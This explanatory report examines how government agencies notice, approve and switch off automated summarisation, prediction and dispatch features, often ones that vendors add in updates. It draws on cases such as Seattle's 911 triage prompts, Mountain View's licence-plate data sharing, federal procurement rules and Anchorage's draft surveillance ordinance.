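# Approving, recording and switching off automated summarisation, prediction and dispatch tools in government

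## Summarisation, prediction and dispatch tools in government

Government agencies use software to summarise records, forecast events and help decide where to send people and vehicles. Emergency call centres have for decades used computer-aided dispatch systems, which log calls and show which crews are free. A newer problem is that suppliers add automated functions to systems agencies already own, often in a routine update at no extra charge, so an agency can acquire a crime forecasting tool without having decided to buy one.

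A feature is one automated function of a software product that someone can describe, and ideally switch on or off, separately from the rest. Activation means making a feature available for real work, whether through an official, the supplier or a default setting.

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, put the share of 911 centres using, piloting or evaluating AI at 42 per cent, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure is better evidence of interest than of use, because it includes centres that are only considering the software. Not every automated tool is AI. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a study of 200 government uses, found long-standing systems that follow rules written by people, selective use of machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) and only a little generative AI.

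### Three kinds of tool

A summarisation tool turns a long record, such as a transcript, a case file or a recorded call, into a shorter text for an official to read. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of one such tool, which condenses transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases. It uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, called the tool an aid to casework and said that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. This is a fair account of what the software does, but it omits the influence a summary can have. If an official relies on the summary instead of the transcript, a detail missing from the summary may not be considered in the decision.

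A prediction tool uses records of past events, usually with some current information, to produce a score, a ranking or a map. It may rank people, places or cases, and officials use the ranking to decide where to look first, such as which tax returns to audit or which streets to patrol. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists better forecasting and fraud detection among the benefits governments can get from AI. Until 2020, the Los Angeles Police Department used PredPol, a commercial product that marked small squares on a map as likely places for crime.

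Anyone who has the original transcript can check a summary against it. An official can test a forecast of the next shift's burglaries only against what happens later, which depends in part on where the police went.

A dispatch tool takes in a call for help or an alert, often with the locations of possible responders, and either recommends whom to send or issues the order itself. The Seattle Fire Department has used a tool that makes recommendations on live calls since December 2023. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, described how software from Corti, a Danish company, analyses every 911 medical call and shows the dispatcher a message when the call looks suitable for a nurse-staffed telephone line instead of an immediate ambulance. Callers whom dispatchers transfer to that line may wait hours if they turn out to need an ambulance, so a bad recommendation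 can delay a sick person's care.

Like a crew, a drone in the air is a dispatched unit, whether a person or a program launched it. In November 2026 the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, advanced a programme of police drones that can give information to officers on their way to emergency calls, according to BirminghamWatch's *City Council advances drone program to aid Birmingham Police responses* (2026).

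### Informing, recommending and acting

An agency cannot tell from the kind of tool how much the software does by itself. A feature informs when it gives an official material without suggesting what to do about it. It recommends when it proposes a particular course of action, which an official must accept before anything happens. It acts when its output takes effect without anyone's agreement. The 911 agencies of Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, have gone some way towards using features that act. Beekman reported that AI agents now answer their non-emergency lines.

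The FAA's *Automation* (2003), design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation broadly, as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation more finely, into four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A tool that informs automates the first two stages, one that recommends also automates part of the choice, and one that acts also carries the action out.

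The same paper sets out a ten-step scale of automation. At one of the middle steps, which products use, the computer carries out an action unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. This counts as acting, even if a supplier describes the countdown as human approval, because the action goes ahead without approval if the dispatcher is busy with another call.

Any of the three kinds of tool can inform, recommend or act. A crime prediction tool informs if it shows a map on the briefing-room screen, recommends if it proposes a patrol route, and acts if it enters the route in the shift's assignments. Even a summarisation tool can act, by copying a "priority" line from its summary into the field that orders the queue of waiting calls.

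A small manual step often keeps a feature on the near side of that line. Seattle scheduled a pilot of another Corti product to start in August 2026 and run for at least six months. The software transcribes what paramedics and patients say to each other and picks out facts such as blood pressure and medicines. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) classes it as a system that "cannot act without human intervention". The paramedic corrects the transcript, checks the extracted facts, and cuts and pastes them into the medical records software, because the pilot doesn't connect the two programs. If a later update linked the programs and dropped the checking step, the extracted text would go straight into the patient's record.

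One product may well inform, recommend and act. Oracle's *Feature Summary* lists what a single update adds to the company's software for permits, licensing and inspections, including an AI agent that summarises inspection history, another that advises on the prescreening of building plans, and automated scheduling of recurring inspections. To judge by their names, the first informs, the second recommends and the third acts. Of the three, only the scheduling function is not labelled as AI. The combination makes ordinary commercial sense because once a platform holds an agency's records and calendar, the supplier needs little more to build functions that read the records and fill the calendar.

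An agency can also use one supplier's software to inform staff at first and to recommend actions later. Seattle fire officials first used Corti's AI only on finished calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions, and the live prompts came later. In 2025 the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, said the next step was to turn the system on for more serious calls.

Officials often answer worries about a tool that makes recommendations by saying that a person decides. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that Seattle's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, did so before the city council in September 2026, though he also acknowledged a gap in oversight. The department told Beekman that it does not penalise dispatchers who ignore the prompts. Such a penalty would make the recommendations close to orders. But the prompts seem to have changed what happened to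 callers. Corti credited them in its publicity with a 50 per cent rise in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the fire department later corrected to 32 per cent. A before-and-after figure does not prove that the prompts caused the rise, and Corti maintains that the rise matched the department's protocols. Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers' habits more consistent, but they did not, so dispatchers were evidently not all following the software in the same way.

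US federal policy is sceptical that human involvement removes the risks of AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum that binds federal agencies but not city police forces, counts risks from AI whether the software only informs a decision, partially automates it or fully automates it. The memorandum also covers applications that silently decline to act. For example, a caller who gets no ambulance is affected by a decision even if nobody saw it being made.

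Letting a tool act without a person's approval can be safer than making it wait. The memorandum gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to work immediately to prevent harm. Agencies must still decide who oversees such a mechanism and who is responsible for it.

### What "proportionate" means

Review is proportionate when the testing, paperwork and senior staff time it takes rise with the harm the feature could do. The Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies that risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". Harm depends on how badly a mistake could hurt someone, how many people it could affect, and whether anybody would notice in time to correct it. A program that tidies the minutes of a staff meeting may use the same language model as one that condenses emergency calls, but an agency that reviewed both equally would spend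 too much effort on the minutes or too little on the calls.

The words "intended use" matter in that sentence because the effect of a fault depends on how the software is used. A fault in software that checks finished calls might lead to unfair criticism of a dispatcher, while a fault in software that gives prompts during a call might delay an ambulance. A single review of the supplier at the start would not have caught this difference.

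Seattle illustrates how too little review misses harm. In 2019 a city technology officer warned the fire department that experimenting with AI on medical calls posed equity risks, and recommended that it plan to share details with the public. Those recommendations apparently had almost no effect, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*. The live prompts then began without any public review. When Beekman asked about them in 2026, the department had not told callers about the software and had no figures to share on whether it improved their outcomes.

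None of this proves that the prompts harmed anyone. In the best-known case involving the nurse line, a retiree waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead. That was in 2022, before the prompts existed. Because the review was thin, the city cannot tell whether callers are better or worse off.

The fire department put the note-taking pilot through the city's full process and completed a long written assessment, in which it concedes that errors in a medical record can be life-impacting but relies on the paramedic to check the text twice. The live prompts, which can affect whether an ambulance is sent at all, had received neither. This contrast seems to support Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, who told Beekman that "the governance is not matching the stakes".

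Too much review can also do harm. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* treats failure to adopt AI as a risk in itself, because agencies miss chances to improve services. The asylum tool suggests how much time an agency might forgo. In an earlier answer under the same title, Norris reported that officials in the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. Waiting some months to find out whether the summaries are accurate may be well worth that lost time in asylum cases, where a mistake can send someone back to danger, but it would not be worthwhile for the staff minutes. The Office of Management and Budget accordingly tells agencies to cut needless bureaucracy and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

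Heavy review may also encourage evasion. This argument is plausible, though it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on documented cases. A manager who faces a six-month review for a trivial feature has a motive to describe it as something else, or to switch it on without telling anyone. Staff who cannot get an approved summariser may paste case notes into a public chatbot. In either case, the agency knows less about the tools in use than it would under a lighter process.

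### An invented example

The following case is invented. A city police department runs a single platform for records and dispatch. Call-takers use it to enter emergency calls, officers use it to file reports, and dispatchers use its map to choose a unit and confirm the dispatch order. The supplier then releases an update with three new features.

| Feature | What goes in | What comes out | What happens next |
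|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Call summaries | The recorded call and the call-taker's notes | A few lines of text | Dispatchers and responding officers read them |
| (b) Crime forecast | Past incident reports, with times and places | A map ranking areas by expected crime next shift | A supervisor decides where to place patrols |
| (c) Automatic dispatch | The location of the call and of each free unit | An order to the nearest unit | The unit goes, without a dispatcher's confirmation |

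The call summaries and the forecast map provide information, while automatic dispatch takes action. If the supplier added suggested patrols to the map, the forecast would also make recommendations.

Real cities buy similar platforms. Wu (2026), in *Sacramento's Axon contract buys body cams, AI analysis and more*, reported that Sacramento's council had conditionally approved a $17.7 million contract with Axon, a police equipment company. The contract covers body cameras, Tasers and software that combines camera footage and licence-plate readings on one map. The council required, among other things, that the city own the data and opt out of Axon's AI training. Sacramento's council could set these conditions when it approved the contract, whereas in the invented city the features arrive after the contract is already in force.

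Automatic dispatch is probably the simplest of the three as software. It compares distances and picks the shortest, so some legal definitions of AI would exclude it. It also removes the one person who could notice that the nearest car is across a river with no bridge, or has only one officer for an armed robbery. The features also affect one another, since if supervisors place patrols according to the forecast, they change which unit is nearest to a call and therefore which officers are sent.

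## How agencies learn that a vendor has added a feature

Whether an agency notices a new feature depends largely on how the vendor delivers it. The hypothetical police department did not have to sign anything to receive its three new features, so it could easily have missed them.

### Routes into an agency

A new feature is hardest to miss when the agency has to buy it separately, because someone has to ask for the money. The purchase also gives other officials a chance to object. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs US federal agencies to bring in a team with expertise in areas such as procurement, privacy and cybersecurity when they plan to buy AI. The team lists the likely risks, and the agency must, as far as practicable, test the product before choosing it.

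A bundled feature comes with a product that the agency bought for another purpose. The purchase request describes the main product and may mention the feature only briefly in an appendix. M-25-22 also exempts any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. To decide what counts, agencies ask whether the public can readily buy the product and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that suggests spellings would probably be exempt. A police dispatch platform probably would not, because suppliers build it for agencies.

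A free trial lets staff use a supplier's feature for a few weeks or months. M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow a formal request for bids, and to renewals, so a trial that involves neither could begin without anyone consulting it. By the time the supplier asks for money, staff may have arranged their work around the tool. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), a set of letters from Berkeley's civilian police oversight board in California, similarly argues that discounted bundles save money at first but give the supplier power over the price once the police depend on the platform.

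The supplier sets the timetable for scheduled updates, which go to every customer and may each contain dozens of changes. The supplier can also change a default setting in a product the agency already runs. This may require no new software, and staff see the same screens as the day before.

### Reading a release table

Release 26C of Oracle's permits and licensing software, described earlier, contained 21 changes, including six AI agents. Oracle published a table with a row for each change. This is better notice than many agencies get, but the table is easy to misread.

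| Change | Impact to existing processes | Action to enable | State on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that monitors permits | None | Setup required | Off |
| Automated scheduling of recurring inspections | None | Setup required | Off |
| Comparison of a licence renewal with earlier activity | Small scale | None | On |
| AI agent that summarises inspection history | Larger scale | Potential setup | Apparently on |

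The last column interprets the two before it. Oracle writes "None" under "Impact to Existing Processes" when a feature arrives switched off and the customer can enable or ignore it. "None" under "Action to Enable" means the feature already works and the customer has nothing left to do. An official who skims the table for "None" could therefore misread half the rows.

By Oracle's definitions, 12 of the 21 changes arrived switched off, including five of the six AI agents. Oracle labels the sixth, which summarises inspection history, "Potential Setup", meaning that the customer may have some configuration to consider. The agent might therefore do nothing until someone configures it, and a customer would have to try it in a test copy of the system to be sure. Oracle's table for release 24D, two years earlier, had a column headed "Delivered Enabled" that gave a yes or no for each of its 18 features,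 five of them yes. The 26C table has no such column to settle the question.

Oracle uses "impact" to mean the effect on the customer's staff and their processes, not the risk to the public. It lists the impact of automated inspection scheduling as "None" because the feature arrives switched off, although once switched on it could affect when an inspector visits a business.

An agency that has declined a feature may also find it mandatory a year later, or may lose the tool it was using instead. In the 26C table, Oracle lists one change that makes compulsory some newer screen design features that earlier releases had already delivered, and another that removes the older mobile apps for inspections. Oracle rated both changes "small scale". Someone at the agency has to read every release table and check it against the features the agency has already turned down.

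### The Mountain View plate readers

A release table does not help when the supplier changes a setting without announcing it. Police in Mountain View, California, began a pilot of Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in August 2024. The cameras photograph the backs of passing vehicles and store the results in a database that police can search. City policy prohibited sharing the data outside California, and the police chief or a deputy had to approve each agency that wanted access. Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) reported that agencies also had to accept the city's rules, which barred using the data for immigration enforcement.

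The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), issued on 30 January, described two breaches of that policy. From August to November 2024, Flock had switched on a nationwide search setting for the city's first camera without the police department's permission or knowledge. Several federal bodies gained access, including offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, an Air Force base in Virginia and the inspector general of the General Services Administration. Flock had also used a statewide search function to open 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the department had not approved. The department disabled that function on 5 January 2026. According to San José Spotlight, it had been on since the first camera was installed, so it ran for more than 16 months. The Berkeley Police Accountability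 Board reported that more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised statewide searches.

Accounts differ on how the department found out about the nationwide setting. The city credits an audit that the department began itself, and says that the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, submitted a public records request while the audit was under way. The Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) says that the discovery followed the newspaper's request. The police chief, Mike Canfield, told the newspaper that Flock had not informed the department when it turned the setting on or off.

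The discovery came too late for Flock to determine whether the federal searches had returned any of the city's plate data, because it had kept no records for the months in question. According to the city, Flock replied that it had improved its systems and no longer enabled any sharing outside California. This is a promise about future sharing and does not explain why the company had switched the setting on.

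Canfield turned off all 30 cameras on 2 February, saying he had lost confidence in the vendor. He also opposed turning them back on, according to The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization*. The city council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract, the Berkeley board reported.

The city valued the cameras, which it said had helped officers investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping. It had also disabled the statewide search on its own, so in principle it could have kept the cameras without that feature. But the department had already set sharing rules once, in a design it worked out with Flock, and could not be confident that its settings would stay unchanged.

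### Contract terms on notice and consent

A contract can require a vendor to give an agency advance notice of a new AI feature, deliver the feature switched off, and allow time to test it. It can also require written consent before anyone activates the feature, and let the agency refuse it while keeping the rest of the product. US federal procurement texts cover notice and testing more fully than consent.

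M-25-22 lists "New Feature Notification" among the subjects that AI contracts must address where applicable, but it says only that agencies "should consider, where relevant" requiring suppliers to notify them before adding AI enhancements, features or components. An agency could therefore comply by considering the requirement and deciding against it. The memorandum is firmer on testing. Suppliers must give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation, and should not have access to the data agencies use for it.

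OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier return to the old version if the new one fails. This is close to a right of refusal, but it applies only when the new version performs poorly. A city might not want its police to use a crime forecast even if it meets every technical standard.

M-25-22 applies only to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them, so a renewal is a good time to ask for better terms. State and city agencies can copy the wording, but the memorandum does not bind them.

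The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, has gone further by drafting a standard contract clause. Its first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required suppliers replacing an AI model to make a reasonable effort to let agencies use the old and new models side by side. This overlap would have lasted at least 30 days before the old model was withdrawn, or 15 days for a minor version. A second draft in June narrowed the clause to large language models that process government data. It also exempted models embedded in common commercial products, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained.

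Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA had issued the final clause as a policy effective from 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking, and that contracting officers could add it to existing contracts. The clause expressly includes document and productivity tools that contain AI, so it covers some of the bundled features that M-25-22 leaves out. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This is useful because an administrator who installs an update may have to click through new terms without the authority to agree to them.

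The notice provision covers only material changes that make outputs more biased, weaken safeguards or degrade performance. A supplier has seven days to tell the government about such a change. A supplier will usually regard a new feature as an improvement, so it would have no reason to send a notice. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, so it can in effect refuse a change after the fact. Because the clause concerns only language models, it would probably cover only one of the invented city's three features, the call summaries, even if the city were a federal agency.

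The Berkeley board proposed a stronger rule, which would require "the city's written consent before Flock activates, modifies, or expands platform features" that affect access to data, sharing or searches. It objected to a section of the city's proposed contract with Flock that let the company make any upgrade it thought necessary to remain competitive. The board described this section as the mechanism behind the silent activation in Mountain View. That is plausible, but Mountain View's contract may have had different terms.

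A consent requirement has little effect if the agency has no remedy when the supplier ignores it. Under the proposed contract, Berkeley could leave early only if Flock became insolvent or closed, or if the city proved a material breach that Flock had failed to fix within 30 days. Flock could presumably fix an unauthorised activation by switching the setting off again, which would keep the contract in force. The board therefore also asked for financial penalties for unauthorised activation and a right to end the contract without proving a breach.

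The agency must also be able to detect a violation. The board recommended that police check the platform's access logs at least monthly. Monthly checks might have exposed the unapproved California searches in Mountain View within weeks, if the logs recorded them and Flock let the department see the logs.

### FedRAMP's change notices

Many agencies use software that runs on a supplier's computers, where the supplier can change it for everyone at once. Until 2026, FedRAMP, the programme that certifies the security of cloud services for US federal agencies, required suppliers to submit a request before making larger changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that suppliers would no longer have to "ask the government for permission to improve their own service", and they now give notice of changes instead.

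The rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) took their present form in June. They require suppliers to sort each significant change into a type, which determines when suppliers must tell their customers.

| Type of change | When agencies hear of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No formal notice | Ordinary security patches and fixes |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the supplier finishes | A new model in an approved AI service, with no new exposure of federal data |
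| Transformative | At least 30 business days before work starts, again at least 10 before, and twice afterwards | A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way |

A change that would move the service into a different certification class needs a new assessment. Services that are already certified must follow the notice rules from 1 January 2027, but those on the older of FedRAMP's two certification paths have until 1 June.

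A notice must explain how the change affects customers and what they need to configure, and must name the person who approved it. Suppliers can choose how to deliver it. During the trial of the scheme, most sent an email and uploaded a copy to a secure site. If the address an agency gave the supplier belongs to someone who has since left, the agency may receive valid notice without knowing it.

Agencies have lost their limited right to opt out. The December 2025 version of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* required suppliers to let agencies opt out of transformative changes "whenever feasible". The June 2026 rules contain no such requirement, and FedRAMP's edits in October did not restore it. While the scheme was optional, suppliers on the older path needed the agreement of all their active agency customers before adopting it, according to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*,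 but in effect those agencies would not be asked for consent again.

FedRAMP sorts changes mainly by their effect on security, which is a poor guide to their effect on the public. Suppose a federal police force used the invented city's platform, and the crime forecast ran on the supplier's existing servers and used data already stored there. The supplier might reasonably classify the forecast as adaptive. The force would then hear about it up to two weeks after it went live, even though it could change which neighbourhoods officers patrolled the night it was switched on.

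### Can updates wait for consent?

Suppliers have a serious argument against asking every customer before an update. Updates often carry security fixes, and a cloud supplier usually runs the same software for all its customers. If one agency took three months to approve an update, a known weakness could stay open for everyone. The alternative is a separate version for government, which costs more and tends to fall behind. FedRAMP says the old permission process was one of the largest incentives for suppliers to create such versions.

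This is a good reason to let suppliers install fixes without delay, but it does not show that they need to switch on new features at the same time. FedRAMP's rules distinguish between the two. Ordinary patches need no notice, and in an emergency a supplier can make even a transformative change first and explain it later. A contract could keep both exceptions and still require consent before a new feature goes live. Oracle already delivers updates with most features off until the customer enables them. Flock's nationwide search opened the city's data to more people, so security is a reason not to switch it on.

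The suppliers' argument is stronger when an update replaces something the agency already uses. A company cannot maintain every old language model indefinitely, and an outdated component may be a security risk. An agency with a permanent veto could force the supplier to support software that nobody else runs. GSA's draft was a reasonable compromise because it would have given agencies time to compare the old and new models without the right to keep the old one for ever.

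Consent also takes staff time. A small police department that had to approve all 21 changes in a release like Oracle's would probably start signing without reading. The Berkeley board's wording reduces this work by requiring consent only for features that affect access to data, sharing or searches. For the tools discussed here, an agency would also want to require consent for any feature that recommends or takes an action. It could then accept the rest of each update automatically, as long as the features it wants to hold back can be switched off separately.

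In the invented city, the supplier emails its release notes to the platform's administrator a month before the update. The call summaries will arrive switched on, the crime forecast will need to be set up, and automatic dispatch will stay off until someone ticks a box. Under the contract, the supplier must give notice, but the city has no right to refuse the update. The administrator asks the supplier to deliver the summaries switched off, and the supplier agrees because other customers have asked for the same thing. The administrator also saves a copy of every setting the night before the update and compares it with the new settings the next morning, to catch any changes the notes left out.

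## Which new features need approval

Once an agency knows that a feature has arrived, it has to decide whether the feature needs approval. Most approval rules depend on one fact about the technology, such as its price, whether the product is new, or what staff will use it for. These rules work well enough for a van full of cameras, but less well for an update that adds a crime forecast to software the police already own, because the update costs nothing and nobody has bought a new product.

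### Price and product

A price threshold is hard to dispute, and a finance office can enforce it by refusing to pay invoices that lack the right signature. A December 2025 proposal from the City of Little Rock, Arkansas, would require a vote of the city's board on technology purchases of $50,000 or more and on multi-year surveillance contracts totalling more than $50,000. The board would have to take each one as a separate item open to public discussion, rather than in a batch with routine business. The city manager would still handle cheaper purchases.

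A free feature never reaches the price threshold. Little Rock's proposal does have some triggers that don't depend on price. They include new data-sharing agreements with outside agencies, grant applications, and policy changes that significantly affect how staff deploy or use technology. The last of these could cover a free crime forecast if the police wrote a new policy for it, but they would not need approval if they used the forecast under their existing patrol policy. The proposal also makes acquisitions under $50,000 "not subject to this ordinance", which a city lawyer might take to exempt a free feature even if it met one of the other triggers.

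A proposal from the City of Austin, Texas, would require departments to get council approval before they accept money for surveillance technology outside the annual budget, including grants and donations. A grant can pay for equipment that never appears in the city's own spending plans. The requirement would not cover a function that a supplier adds to its own software, because the supplier gives the city no money.

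A threshold also lets some substantial spending through. In September 2026, Anchorage, Alaska, reported ten contracts too small to need a vote by the Assembly, its elected council. They totalled about $1.75 million, according to Alaska News' *Anchorage reports $1.75M in September contracts below the Assembly approval line* (2026), and one bought AI that monitors the city's computer network. The contracts averaged $175,000, so Anchorage's threshold must be more than three times as high as Little Rock's. Buying network monitoring without a vote may well be sensible, but the price alone isn't enough to judge that.

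Some agencies review every new product, whatever its price. This catches free trials of unfamiliar software, which a price threshold misses. But it misses features added to a product the agency already uses, so all 21 changes in Oracle's permits release would have passed without review. New Zealand Police has tried to avoid this problem with a policy that covers both new technology and new uses of technology it already has.

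### New purposes

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, publishes *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*, a model bill for city councils. Under the bill, a city agency needs the council's approval to acquire or borrow surveillance technology, with or without payment. It also needs approval to use its existing technology for a purpose, in a manner or in a place that the council has not approved.

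Anchorage's traffic cameras show why the second requirement is useful. The city installed about 280 of them so that engineers could watch congestion and check signal timing. Police began asking for clips, and the requests took up more and more of the engineers' time. In February 2025 the two departments signed an agreement that gave police direct access through a workstation. According to Alaska News' *Mayor's substitute would keep Anchorage license plate readers* (2026), the agreement never went to the Assembly for approval. The police had bought no cameras, so neither a price threshold nor a new-product test would have required approval. The ACLU's test would have, because the cameras were now being used for a new purpose.

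The test depends heavily on how the council worded its first approval. If a council approves a dispatch platform "for public safety", almost no later feature will have a new purpose, whereas approval "for recording emergency calls" may mean that staff need a public hearing before they can print a list of calls. For the test to work, the council has to describe the permitted uses in some detail when it probably knows little about the software.

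Someone must also notice that the use has changed. Suppose supervisors in the invented city start using the call summaries to judge call-takers' performance. The summaries now affect people's careers, although the supplier has released no update and nobody has changed a setting. A test based on purpose covers this change in principle, unlike one based on purchases or software versions, but in practice the supervisors would have to realise that they needed permission.

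The bill's biggest limitation here is that it covers only surveillance technology. Dispatch software that does no surveillance can still get someone killed by sending a police car to the wrong address.

### "Significant modification"

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on federal use of AI, M-25-21, uses the term "significant modification" for a change to an AI application, or to the conditions in which people use it, that meaningfully alters its effect on rights or safety. The typical sign is that earlier tests, training or documents have become misleading. A change of purpose or setting can count as a significant modification even if the supplier has not changed the software.

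Seattle first used Corti's AI to check finished 911 calls, then to prompt dispatchers during live ones. Although the memorandum does not bind the city, the move to live prompts looks like a significant modification. Tests on finished calls could show whether the software recognised a skipped question, but not how a dispatcher with a frightened caller on the line would respond to a prompt, so it would have been misleading to justify the live use with those tests.

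This test is probably the best one for a tool that an agency has already reviewed, because it checks whether the old review still holds. It is much less useful for a tool nobody reviewed, because an agency with no tests, training or documents has nothing that could become misleading. The first AI feature in an old records system also isn't a modification of an AI application, since the system had no AI before. Federal agencies have to identify it as a new use of AI.

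It is harder to decide when a feature needs approval if it changes gradually. A supplier may replace its language model four times in a year, with each version only slightly different from the last. No single replacement makes the original tests misleading, but by the end of the year the product may be quite different from the one the agency tested. The agency can deal with this by comparing each new version with the one it tested rather than with the previous version.

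### The summary button in office software

M-25-21's definition of an "AI system" also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, which matters for bundled features. The definition comes from the 2022 Advancing American AI Act, which gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples of such products.

Many office packages now have a button that summarises a document. The package would pass the procurement memorandum's test for a common commercial product, so the button seems to fall outside the definition. This is sensible when an official summarises the minutes of a staff meeting, and a hearing on each new function in a word processor would be excessive.

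But an official could use the same button on the transcript of an asylum interview. The result would be much like a summary from the Home Office's tool, but no one would have piloted and evaluated this use first, as the Home Office did with its tool.

The memorandum's strictest requirements could cover this second use. They apply to high-impact AI, a category that depends on whether an output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This test looks at how the output is used, regardless of which software produced it. Some products fall outside the memorandum's definition of an AI system. The better reading is that this exclusion spares agencies from reviewing the product itself, but an official who decides cases from its summaries still needs approval to do so. An agency could argue that the whole memorandum doesn't apply to such a product,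 but that reading would let it avoid review of a dangerous use by choosing ordinary software.

The exclusion also gives suppliers an incentive to bundle AI features, because bundling may remove the duty to review them. A summariser sold as a separate add-on probably isn't exempt, since it has no substantial use apart from AI, but the same summariser probably becomes exempt if the supplier includes it in the standard package.

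### The Anchorage ordinance

Anchorage's Assembly spent the autumn of 2026 arguing over which of these tests to write into law. The dispute began in September 2025, when the Assembly approved a five-year contract with Axon worth about $11.8 million. The contract covered Tasers, body cameras, drones, plate readers and a real-time crime centre, a room where police can view up to 750 camera feeds. Alaska Public Media (2025) reported that most of the money would come from a tax voters had approved in 2021 to pay for body cameras.

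The price threshold did force a vote on so large a contract, but members learned little about what each part cost. Axon priced its products in overlapping bundles, so the contract does not disclose what the city paid for the surveillance functions, according to Alaska News. The contract lists 375 licences for a product called Auror at no separate charge. The Assembly's own briefing papers described the plate readers, a drone detection system and two unspecified tools as free. City law at the time did not govern plate readers or the crime centre. The police chief, Sean Case, adopted policies for them in February 2026, and the chief could also change those policies without a vote.

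Three Assembly members responded in August with a draft ordinance, Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-108* (2026). It would require the Assembly's approval before any city agency acquired surveillance technology or materially expanded what it already had, "regardless of dollar value". This would cover free trials, demonstrations and beta tests, as well as changes to contracts that the Assembly had already approved. At least 14 days before a public hearing, the agency would have to publish a report describing every capability of the technology, including those it did not plan to use.

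The Assembly could then approve the technology for up to 90 days at a time, until it added a permanent authorisation to the city code. McCormick, Scout and Volland (2026) explained in *Assembly Memorandum No. AM 554-2026* that they had taken this procedure from the city's existing rules on facial recognition and applied it to all surveillance technology. They wanted the Assembly, not vendors, to control what the police could do.

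Two clauses dealt with features that nobody had asked for. The first required an agency to tell the Assembly if a product it bought had a capability it did not intend to use. The agency also had to disable that capability where technically possible and certify each year that it remained unused. Anyone who later wanted to switch it on would need the Assembly's approval. The draft also kept an existing exception for facial recognition that a city cannot delete from a product.

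The second clause covered changes initiated by vendors. It prohibited agencies from enabling certain features without approval, including sharing data outside the city, live audio, tracking people from one camera to another, searching for people by their appearance, "other automated analysis" and anything else that materially expanded surveillance. If an agency learned from a vendor that such a feature was available or active, it had to disable the feature where technically possible and tell the Assembly in writing within ten days.

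The draft also made it a violation to "permit to remain enabled" a feature the vendor had switched on. This rule was strict because police could break it by doing nothing, but it would have given them a reason to check their settings. The ten-day deadline was weaker because it ran from the vendor's notice. In Mountain View, Flock gave no notice when it opened the city's plate-reader data to a nationwide search, so under Anchorage's draft the ten days would never have started. Starting the deadline on the day anyone discovered the feature would have avoided this problem.

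The procedure would have been burdensome. "Other automated analysis" could cover both a tool that sharpens a blurred number plate and one that follows a person across the city, and each might have needed a published report, a hearing and a new vote every 90 days. A department whose supplier releases dozens of changes at once would probably have left nearly all of them switched off. The sponsors might have accepted that, but it would not have satisfied police who wanted to sharpen a blurred plate.

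Mayor Suzanne LaFrance offered a substitute that put some protections in the city code and left most details to police policy. At a meeting on 20 October, she warned that other versions and amendments would halt joint operations with state and federal agencies, including investigations of human trafficking. The municipal attorney's office objected more generally to detailed rules in code. It argued that if the code set a 14-day limit on keeping data, the Assembly would have to pass a new ordinance to keep anything for a fifteenth day. One could make the same argument against a fixed list of prohibited features, though the draft's catch-all about material expansion would have kept the list from going out of date.

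The members strengthened the substitute that night. The mayor's text let the Assembly suspend an agency's use of a tool if the agency had broken the rules "knowingly, materially, and consistently". Members changed "and" to "or", according to Alaska News' *Anchorage Assembly amends proposed police surveillance rules, then runs out of time* (2026). The change matters when a vendor switches on a feature without the police knowing, because they cannot then break a rule knowingly. With "and", the Assembly could not have suspended the tool in that case, however serious the breach.

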